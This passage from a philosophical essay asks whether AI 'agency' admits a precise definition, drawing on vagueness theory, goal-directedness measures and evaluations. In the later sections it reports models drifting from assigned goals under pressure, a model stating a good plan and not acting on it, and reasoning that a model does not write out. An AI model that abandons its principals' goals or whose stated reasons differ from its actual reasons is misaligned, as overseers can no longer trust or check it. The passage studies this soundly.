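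When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even where the human and the AI made the same decision. People therefore respond to what kind of thing is acting as well as to what it decides. In another variation, the story mentioned the AI's developer. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause, which lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. This gives only partial support to Timaite and Castelle's worry that calling a product an agent protects the company behind it, since the user benefited in this story.

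### A cluster of features or an imperfect detector?

People attribute agency more readily as cues accumulate, and different cues can have the same effect. A cluster view predicts this, because it holds that the features people respond to are what make something an agent. But people would behave the same way if they were trying to detect a single, well-defined property from imperfect evidence.

Suppose there is a fact about whether something is an agent, but people can't see it directly. Someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a strange object is an agent. Assume that each of three cues (a face, a response to what people do, and movement without a push) is four times as common among agents as among other things, and that the cues are independent. Each cue the person notices then multiplies the odds by four.

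| Cues noticed | Odds | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The judgements are graded, no cue is necessary, and any two cues are as good as any other two, but being an agent is all or nothing. People who believed that the cues themselves make something an agent to some degree could give the same ratings.

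The two explanations make different predictions about how people will judge once they know all the relevant facts. Experimenters could briefly show people a doll and a plain box. The doll has a face and seems to answer when spoken to, but it plays the same recordings whatever anyone says. The box represents a target, compares routes to it and takes another when something blocks the way. The experimenters could then show people how each works and how it behaves in many other situations. If people are detecting a well-defined property, such as the inner representation of a goal, informed people should mostly agree that the box is an agent and the doll is not, and giving the box a face should make no further difference, just as a whale's fishlike shape makes none to people who know that it is a mammal.

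On a cluster view, a face or a responsive manner would still count toward agency, and well-informed people would still regard a system with about half the features as a borderline case. If agency is a projection, the answers of equally well-informed people should vary with their moods and motives, and they would have no further fact to appeal to.

The experimenters would have to ask for considered judgements, because a face may still give the impression of an agent after someone has decided that there isn't one. Similarly, two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. The experimenters would also have to ask each person about many systems. If people use different exact definitions, the average will look graded even though each person's answers switch sharply from no to yes.

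*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a related question. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. Those told only that Corion acts independently rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those told that it doesn't. In a separate experiment, people told that Corion has feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than people told that it has none.

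In two further experiments with 2,192 people, the descriptions of Corion covered both its autonomy and its feelings. What people read about its autonomy now explained only about 2% of the variation in how much feeling they saw in it, after controlling for what they had read about its feelings. The figure was roughly 30% in the experiment that left feelings out, where people had mostly used autonomy as evidence of feeling.

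We would expect that pattern from detection, but participants in these experiments could easily produce it by repeating what they were told. Someone who has just read that Corion has no moods or emotions can give it a low rating for feeling by remembering the sentence. A version of the test for agency would therefore have to describe how a system works without saying whether it has goals, and leave people to judge that themselves.

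## Does graded membership rule out a precise definition?

People's ratings of AI systems vary by degree, and so do scores on scales of autonomy or planning. This variation does not by itself show that "agent" cannot have a precise definition, even though a definition seems to sort things into two groups and agency seems to come in many amounts. A category can look graded for several reasons, and they have different consequences for a definition.

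Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but a penguin is just as much a bird. Degree of membership is how far a thing belongs to a category, and it can be exact, as when a glass is three-quarters full. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does for men of middling height. A category has several dimensions if more than one measurement affects whether something belongs to it. An airline may limit the length, width, depth and weight of cabin bags, but each bag still either passes or fails.

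The cabin bag shows that a category can have several dimensions without degrees or vagueness, and the glass shows that it can have degrees without vagueness. Vagueness is harder to find without either of the others. "Tall" depends on a single measurement, but a man of two metres is a better example of a tall man than one of 1.85 metres, and many people would say that someone in between tall and short is tall to some extent. Theories of vagueness differ on whether every borderline case is a partial member.

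Agency may have all four features, so anyone who argues from one of them has to show that it, rather than another of the four, prevents a definition.

### Better and worse odd numbers

Typicality is the easiest to test, because some categories have definitions that everybody knows. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated the experiments that psychologists had used as evidence that everyday categories have a family-resemblance structure. They tested four categories with well-known definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure) and four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable).

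In one experiment, people rated how good an example each item was of its category. They gave graded ratings for exactly defined categories as well as everyday ones, rating 8 as a better even number than 34, for instance. In another, people had to confirm as fast as they could that an item belonged to its category, and they were quicker with the better examples in both types of category. In the third, new participants first said whether membership was a matter of degree. According to Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, everyone said that being an even number is all or nothing, and many said the same of being a fruit. The participants then gave graded ratings to the examples in every category.

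These results show that graded typicality does not imply graded membership. It also does not imply that a concept lacks a definition, because "even number" has a definition and the participants knew it.

The experiments do not show that "fruit" has a definition, because a test that gives the same result for "fruit" and "even number" cannot be used to tell which of them has one. Armstrong and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that such tests reveal nothing about the structure of concepts. Laurence and Margolis think this goes too far. People may well have a prototype of an even number and use it for quick judgements without supposing that it settles which numbers are even. On this view, typicality reflects the usual signs that something belongs to a category. Grey hair and a liking for baking are signs that a woman is a grandmother, but she is one because she has a grandchild.

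Several psychologists have developed this distinction into a dual theory of concepts, in which each concept has a core that determines membership and a quicker procedure for identifying members. For "agent", the quick procedure might respond to cues such as faces, while the core might be the inner representation of a goal. But nobody has produced an agreed core for "agent", and Laurence and Margolis point out that adding a prototype does not supply the missing definition.

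As "bachelor" showed, a vague word can still have a definition. Laurence and Margolis explain why using the example of a black cat. Something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat. A very dark grey cat is a borderline case of a black cat because it is a borderline case of being black. The definition therefore has the same borderline cases as the term it defines. Vagueness is a problem only if a definition must also be precise.

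### One scale for typicality and membership

Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but both are fully birds. From cases like this, some psychologists have concluded that judgements of typicality and membership must come from different mental processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argues that both could come from one process that assesses how similar a thing is to the prototype or to remembered examples. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a certain level, climbs through a borderline region, and then stays at 1. In the same way, the notes at the top of a piano are all high notes, although each is higher than the last.

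Hampton gives a formula for the climb. Let S be a thing's similarity to the prototype, L the level where the borderline region begins and H the level where it ends. Membership M is then

M = 2 × [(S − L) / (H − L)]² in the lower half of the region

M = 1 − 2 × [(H − S) / (H − L)]² in the upper half

Suppose L is 4 and H is 8. Things with similarities of 5, 6 and 7 have memberships of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. Things with similarities of 8 and 10 both have a membership of 1, though the one with a similarity of 10 is more typical.

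Hampton tested this threshold model on data from *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), in which 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a particular category and other students rated how typical the items were. When Hampton plotted the share of "yes" answers against typicality for 482 of the items, the points lay close to the S-shaped curve that the model predicts.

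The students made all 540 decisions twice, in separate sessions. They agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about clear members, like a chair as furniture, and clear non-members, like a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed with one another about intermediate items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. According to a textbook account quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, they reversed their answers on 22% of the intermediate items and on under 3% of the clear ones. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the reversals, because it would have affected the clear cases too.

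Like the average ratings of minds, such figures don't directly give a degree of membership. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, chess might be a sport to degree 0.6, each person might be unsure, or 60% might be certain that it is and 40% certain that it isn't. Hampton notes that the students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another, so part of the disagreement came from stable differences between people.

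Like any rule with a cut-off, the threshold model technically gives a necessary and sufficient condition, as Hampton admits. But the threshold can shift between people and occasions, and the condition does little to explain what the word means. Someone who wanted to know what agents are would not be satisfied with the answer that they are sufficiently similar to typical agents.

### From a thermostat to a planner

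The threshold's uncertain position leads to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* explains it with grains of sand. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then removing grains one at a time leads to the false conclusion that a single grain makes a heap.

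Agency has its own version. Imagine a series of 100,000 heating controllers, each with a program only slightly different from the one before. Number 1 is an ordinary thermostat. Later ones predict the temperature a little further ahead, compare a few more heating schedules or control one more device. Number 100,000 runs a whole building. It plans a week ahead, buys electricity when it is cheap, books an engineer when the boiler fails and makes other arrangements if the engineer doesn't come. The argument then runs:

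1. Controller 1 is not an agent.
2. If one controller in the series is not an agent, the next is not an agent either.
3. Therefore controller 100,000 is not an agent.

One could also start at the other end of the series and argue that the thermostat is an agent. Some definitions avoid the puzzle in this case. Russell and Norvig already count the thermostat as an agent, so they would reject the original argument's first premise, that it is not one. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably accept that argument's conclusion, that the last controller is not an agent, because no controller in the series acquires norms that its makers and users did not supply.

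Others may say there is a natural place to draw the line, where a controller first represents an outcome and chooses an action in order to reach it. If so, the second premise is false at that point and there is no paradox. But the programmers could introduce this ability gradually too. An early controller might store a number that only loosely tracks tomorrow's temperature and only sometimes affects what it does. People would then disagree about when the number began to represent anything. Theories of vagueness deal with cases where no natural line appears.

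The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that there is a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. Perhaps controller 41,306 is not an agent and controller 41,307 is. The second premise would then be false, and it would seem true only because nobody can find the exception. Epistemicism is the most encouraging theory for someone who wants a definition, because it holds that every vague word has an exact extension. A precise definition could in principle match that extension, though nobody could ever confirm that it did.

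Hampton objects that the way people use "tall" does not seem able to fix one exact height for it. If Scots and New Zealanders used the word differently, either one nation would be systematically wrong or each would have its own boundary. By the same reasoning, every speaker would have a private boundary. Williamson can reply that use does fix the boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Some evidence suggests that vagueness resembles ignorance. Bonini and colleagues found that the lowest height people would call tall was above the greatest height they would call not tall, and that the same gap appeared for "above average height", which has an exact answer. Hampton considers this weak support because the two judgements differ in many other ways.

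Supervaluationism holds that there are many acceptable places to draw the boundary and that the word's meaning does not single out one of them. Suppose that any cut between controllers 20,000 and 60,000 is acceptable. "Controller 70,000 is an agent" is true, because it is true on every acceptable cut. "Controller 30,000 is an agent" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some acceptable cuts and false on others. The second premise is false, because it fails somewhere on every acceptable cut, though no single controller is where it fails on all of them. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee used this idea to derive degrees of membership. If all the acceptable cuts count equally, controller 30,000 is an agent on a quarter of them, and so is an agent to degree 0.25.

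On this theory, a precise definition of "agent" can be one acceptable way of sharpening the word's existing meaning, but not the uniquely correct account of it. Legislators who need a boundary may draw it at controller 35,000 without making a mistake, as long as they don't claim to have discovered it there. The theory's own boundary is a problem, since it seems arbitrary that cuts should become acceptable at exactly controller 20,000.

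Hampton raises a further problem, which matters more for agency. Kamp and Partee's method requires cases to have an order, so that any cut that counts a man of 1.72 metres as tall also counts a taller man as tall. People respect such constraints. When Hampton and two colleagues showed participants pairs of colours from the border between blue and purple, the participants broke the order only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials. But no single measurement ranks tomatoes, pumpkins and olives as fruit, so the ranking has to come from judgements of similarity, which the method was meant to avoid. The controllers have a clear order only because the example puts them in a single series, and real candidates for agency are more like the fruit, with no single measurement to rank them.

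On theories of degrees of truth, a statement can be partly true. In the simplest version, "controller n is an agent" is true to degree n/100,000, so it is almost wholly false of the thermostat, half true of controller 50,000 and wholly true of the last one. The second premise is then true to degree 0.99999 of each pair of neighbours. Each use of it can lower the degree of truth by only 0.00001, but nearly 100,000 uses can lower it to 0. On this theory, a definition is a rule that gives each thing a degree, and the rule can be exact even if hardly anything has a degree of 0 or 1.

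The best-known theory of this type, Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' degrees of truth, so "Controller 50,000 is an agent and is not an agent" comes out half true, although it looks like a contradiction. Supervaluationism makes it false, because it is false wherever we draw the line between agents and non-agents. Hampton replies that people find such sentences meaningful. They may say that chess both is and isn't a sport, because it is competitive and has a governing body but involves no physical exertion. People also use "or" in ways that ordinary logic doesn't allow. In one of his experiments, nobody classed mushrooms as fruit and only 60% classed them as vegetables, but everyone classed them as "fruits or vegetables".

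Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked what could justify giving something a membership of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton answers that people could once have asked the same about temperature. Before thermometers, they knew that some things were hotter than others, but putting an exact number on the difference would have seemed absurd. A number for agency would likewise need a method of measurement, and researchers have proposed one for goal-directedness.

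### A graded measure with an exact definition

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test for attributing goals into a numerical measure. This measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behavior.

To calculate it, one first writes down a possible goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The next step is to work out how a creature with this goal would behave. A perfect cheese-seeker would always succeed, but a clumsy one can have the same goal, so the method considers every level of success. At each level it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level,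 which avoids building in any further assumptions. "Entropy" is the technical term for randomness here. For a single choice, the resulting behaviour has the form

P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

where P(d) is the probability of option d, U(d) is its expected utility, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β describes how reliably the creature pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the better option.

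The last step compares predictions. One finds the value of β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and measures how much better this prediction is than assuming that the mouse picks at random. The measure of success is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the mouse's actual choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, on whichever side it lies, the score is

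G = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

and the unit is the nat, a unit of information that comes from using natural logarithms. For p = 0.9, the best prediction has an average of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing has an average of ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.368.

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
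| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first and then steeply, so going from 90% to 100% adds almost as much as going from 50% to 90%. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese does not help predict it.

In the bottom row, the mouse that always avoids the cheese is as goal-directed as the one that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither behaviour is likely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

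The measure has several proven properties. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. A system that cannot affect an outcome scores 0 for it. The maximum for a series of decisions is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options in each, so ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9. A higher score may therefore mean only that a task gave the system more opportunities to show its goal.

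They also tried the measure on a simulated grid of 40 squares, with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the way. Scores fell as they made the simulated creature's moves more random. Scores for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

Goal-directedness, measured this way, comes in degrees and has an exact definition. Once someone specifies the decisions, outcomes and utility function, each system gets exactly one score. One could also define a goal-directed system as one that scores above an arbitrary but precise cut-off of, say, 0.3 nats per decision.

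The measure captures only one part of what people mean by agency. A thermostat that always correctly chooses whether to turn the heating on or off scores 0.69 for that choice, the same as the perfect mouse. The score does not reflect whether the system planned, represented its goal or acted for reasons. A defender of the exact definition can accept this, since the measure is meant to capture only goal-directedness.

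### Is the score a fact about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections come from unusual cases. If there is no cheese, all the mouse's strategies are equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The measure gives 0 in both cases, provided that the formal model represents every move as leading to the same outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score of 0 does not show that the mouse lacks the goal when 0 is also the highest possible score. They are right, but this is a limited objection, because MacDermott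 and colleagues treat their measure as one of evidence and say that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, and may want only the protein in it. Swapping the cheese for another kind, or splitting it into its ingredients, would rule out a few of these descriptions but leave countless others, just as Scheffler's crouching cat might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. The measure gives each proposed description an exact score, but when several fit equally well, it does not determine which is the mouse's own goal.

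Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the cheese and respond to each other's decisions. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams cannot contain such loops. Game theorists have methods for these cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection shows that the measure is impractical in many realistic settings, and MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this by saying it may be intractable for large problems. It does not show that there is nothing to measure, as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves caution.

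They also doubt that looking inside the system would help to choose between descriptions. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal and that goals have no distinctive trace. The test was narrow, since it used only raw weights and two artificial tasks, and a method that looked at the networks' activity while they worked might have succeeded. Researchers continue to combine behavioural tests with a search for internal representations, as in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

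How much "objectively" matters here depends on what it means. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems and human override, replies to the worry that goals are only interpretations by pointing out that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. A system's score is exact even though it is relative to a goal, much as motion is relative to a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

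This reply works better for the question "How well does this goal predict the system?" than for "Does the system have goals?", which does not name a goal. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure by taking the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. But if the class includes goals about the system's own actions, every system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score. The broken thermostat gets it, for example, because its goal might be to send its one signal. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model for the text it writes would be uninformative. They suggest measuring goals about outcomes other than the actions themselves, or penalising complicated goals. Either choice makes the definition exact again, but neither follows from the ordinary meaning of "goal". The score also depends on the situations the system encounters,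 because two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings.

### From degrees to no definition

So "agency comes in degrees" does not imply "agency has no definition". Someone can define a graded property by saying how to calculate the degree, as with the glass and the mouse. Adding a cut-off then gives a category with exact boundaries, as does the rule of four features out of six. The objection that any cut-off would be arbitrary applies only to definitions that use one, and does not affect the definition of the degree.

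A stronger argument against a precise definition is that agency is measured on several scales. If there is no agreed way to combine them, as the comparison of Waymo with Claude suggested, there may be no overall degree of agency to which a cut-off could apply. Goal-directedness may itself need dividing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, splits goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation.

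A supervaluationist could also treat every reasonable weighting of the scales as one acceptable way of making "agent" precise. Something that qualifies on all of them is definitely an agent, something that qualifies on none is definitely not, and the remaining cases are unsettled. But this gives a precise definition only if there is a precise list of reasonable weightings, and people who disagree about the weights may also disagree about which weightings are reasonable. Dung's minimum of goal-directedness avoids the need for weights but leaves the other scales out of the definition.

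The stronger argument still needs the premise that no way of combining the scales is better than the rest, and present disagreement does not establish this. Hampton's comparison with temperature shows why. Early alcohol and mercury thermometers gave slightly different readings because the liquids expand differently, and nobody had a principled reason to prefer one. Thermodynamics later supplied a definition that did not depend on any particular liquid, which was possible because the instruments were responding to a single quantity. Whether the scales of agency also respond to a single quantity is partly an empirical question. One way to investigate it is to see whether planning, persistence and the other components rise and fall together in the systems people build.

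## Do the features of agency come apart in AI systems?

If a single quantity lay behind the scales of agency, the features they measure would rise and fall together. In animals they nearly do. A cat that stalks a bird decides for itself when to hunt, moves its own body, keeps going when the bird hops away, and will still prefer the same food the next day. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal can plan a hunt can safely guess that it also persists and has fairly stable preferences, just as someone who sees feathers can guess that an animal lays eggs. As long as such guesses are reliable, "agent" is a useful word even without a definition.

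If AI systems can have some features of agency without others, calling them "agents" can mislead people. Someone who hears that a company's new "agent" can finish a week-long programming project may conclude that it has lasting aims of its own. That doesn't follow if a system can plan without having such aims.

Natural selection probably explains why animals have all the features of agency together. An animal has to find its own food, and planning would be useless to one that never started to move or gave up at the first obstacle. Among humans, the exceptions mostly come from illness or injury. For example, some people with frontal lobe damage can explain what they ought to do next and still fail to do it. AI developers, by contrast, trained language models to predict text and then added other abilities one at a time, so their systems show which features can exist without the rest.

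### One model, four systems

Developers can build at least four kinds of system from one language model.

- A bare language model has learned only to continue text. Given the first half of a recipe, it writes the second half.
- A chat assistant is the same network after further training, in which developers reward it for following instructions and answering helpfully.
- An assistant with tools is the chat assistant inside a scaffold.
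- A long-running agent has a scaffold that also keeps notes between sessions and wakes the model when a timer goes off or a message arrives.

| Feature | Bare language model | Chat assistant | Assistant with tools | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Change with the text | Some, from training | Some, from training | Some, but they may drift |
| Persistence towards a goal | Within one text | Within one conversation | Until the task ends | Across sessions, if its notes preserve the goal |
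| Planning over long tasks | Can write a plan | Can write a plan | Can carry out a plan and revise it | Can do so for longer |
| Starting activity unprompted | No | No | Chooses its next step, but a person starts the task | Yes, if a timer counts |
| Acting directly on the world | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on reasons it represents | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The last three systems can contain the same network. Whether they start activity unprompted and act directly on the world depends almost entirely on the scaffold, and a programmer can change both in an afternoon. Suppose the scaffold sends the model a message at seven every morning to check the inbox and deal with anything urgent. The system now begins work on days when nobody asks it to. One can doubt that it starts the activity itself, because somebody else set the timer, though a cat didn't choose to have hunger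 wake it either. The clearer difference is that the cat's hunger serves the cat, while the timer serves the user, which is why Barandiaran and colleagues would still deny that the system is an agent.

A scaffold can also strengthen features that seem to belong to the model. It can repeat the goal at the start of every session, split a task into parts, or have a second copy of the model check the work. A model that loses track of a task on its own may then keep working on it for days. So, as with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, results for a model without a scaffold may not hold for the same model with one.

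### Persistence towards a goal

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MacDermott and colleagues' score, which depends on how reliably a mouse goes to the cheese, can't tell a mouse with little interest in cheese from one with a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

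GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give 15 cm on average. A model whose skills would allow 17 cm but whose towers average 16 cm scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A clumsier model whose skills allow only 15.8 cm, and which reaches that height, scores 1, although its towers are lower.

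The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block's height contained random error, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and others were to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions also gave each move a one-in-five chance of going wrong and interrupted the model with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c by testing each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulating how well a model with those skills would do if it applied them fully.

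Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every task 30 times in the spring of 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one.

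Ability did not predict these scores well. Two of the OpenAI models were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. So persistence differed from ability in these results, which also suggest that persistence is one fairly general trait rather than a different one in each task.

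A low score has other possible explanations. A model may not have seen how to combine the small skills, though the models seem from the logs to have nearly always known the right approach. It may also have been pursuing a second goal. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that cuts its measurements short could be trading accuracy for brevity. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its skills allowed.

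These eight models are now old, and newer ones may use their abilities more fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a later test of whether an agent's behaviour still suited its goal when its surroundings changed. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But things that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task could still sway it.

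Persistence also means keeping a goal when something else competes with it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They had language models run a simulated investment fund and instructed them to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails from dissatisfied investors and news of more profitable rivals pushed the models towards making money instead, though no message told them to change their goal.

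The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal when nothing disturbs it, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions. When their goal was low emissions and the pressure favoured profit, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. One explanation is that the models already leaned towards low emissions. A sterner instruction, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case.

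In another version, the model first had to make money as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary step lasted, the more the models drifted. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. This resembles habit in rats, which may go on pressing a lever after the food it delivers has lost its value. The best performer by far, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same simulation, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

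### Planning over long tasks

The best-known measurement of how well AI systems complete long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives a model with a scaffold six attempts at each task. It fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the time humans take, and the 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

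Success rates vary widely among tasks of the same length, so the figure does not mean that the system succeeds half the time on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

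Horizons have grown so fast that it has been hard to build tests long enough to measure them. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest, and by May it regarded results above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

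Progress is slower where nobody can check the result automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the update that call for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

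So the ability to carry out long projects depends heavily on the kind of project, and it is a weaker sign of persistence than it seems. METR stresses that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages. A system that does a person's week of work in a few hours has not had to stay on task for a week, as the person has.

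### Preferences and reasons

Economists call preferences consistent if they fit a single ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that fit no single ranking. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. But a model forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no preference, as a person would if made to pick one of two identical pins. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported, also in 2025, that the preferences models express in surveys are unstable when the format of the questions changes.

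Repeating the same question is another way to test stability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models at least 30 times how they would respond to various safety-related situations. When asked about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time. Answers to open-ended questions also varied more when the model reasoned for longer. Some of this variation may be in the wording, because the method compares the meaning of texts only roughly. But if a person gave a new answer each time we asked about being switched off, we would hesitate to say they had a settled preference.

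A model can also make consistent choices in one session without having lasting preferences. It could rank a thousand outcomes without contradiction and then, as the investment experiment suggests, act on a different ranking after reading 50 emails. The preferences that matter for agency are the ones that continue to guide what the system does.

A system acts on a reason it represents only if it has the reason and the reason helps produce the action. Language-model agents seem to meet the first condition unusually clearly, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that such agents have beliefs and desires. The agents' scaffolds store statements of fact and statements of goals in plain English, and the agents consult both when deciding what to do, which is the role that beliefs and desires play in people. Someone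 who thinks that beliefs need more than this role will not accept the argument, since a notebook can also guide a person's actions without having beliefs.

A model's written reasons may also leave out the reasons that produce its action. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of GPT-6 Astra without any written reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so a model can do a good deal of reasoning that no reader sees. With tools and written reasoning, the same model's horizon is about a week. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that written reasoning helps substantially on long projects. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about the blocks shows a different kind of separation, since the model stated a good reason to measure again and did not act on it. People do this too, and philosophers have discussed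 weakness of will since Plato, but in people one can usually point to a competing desire.

### Are more intelligent systems more coherent?

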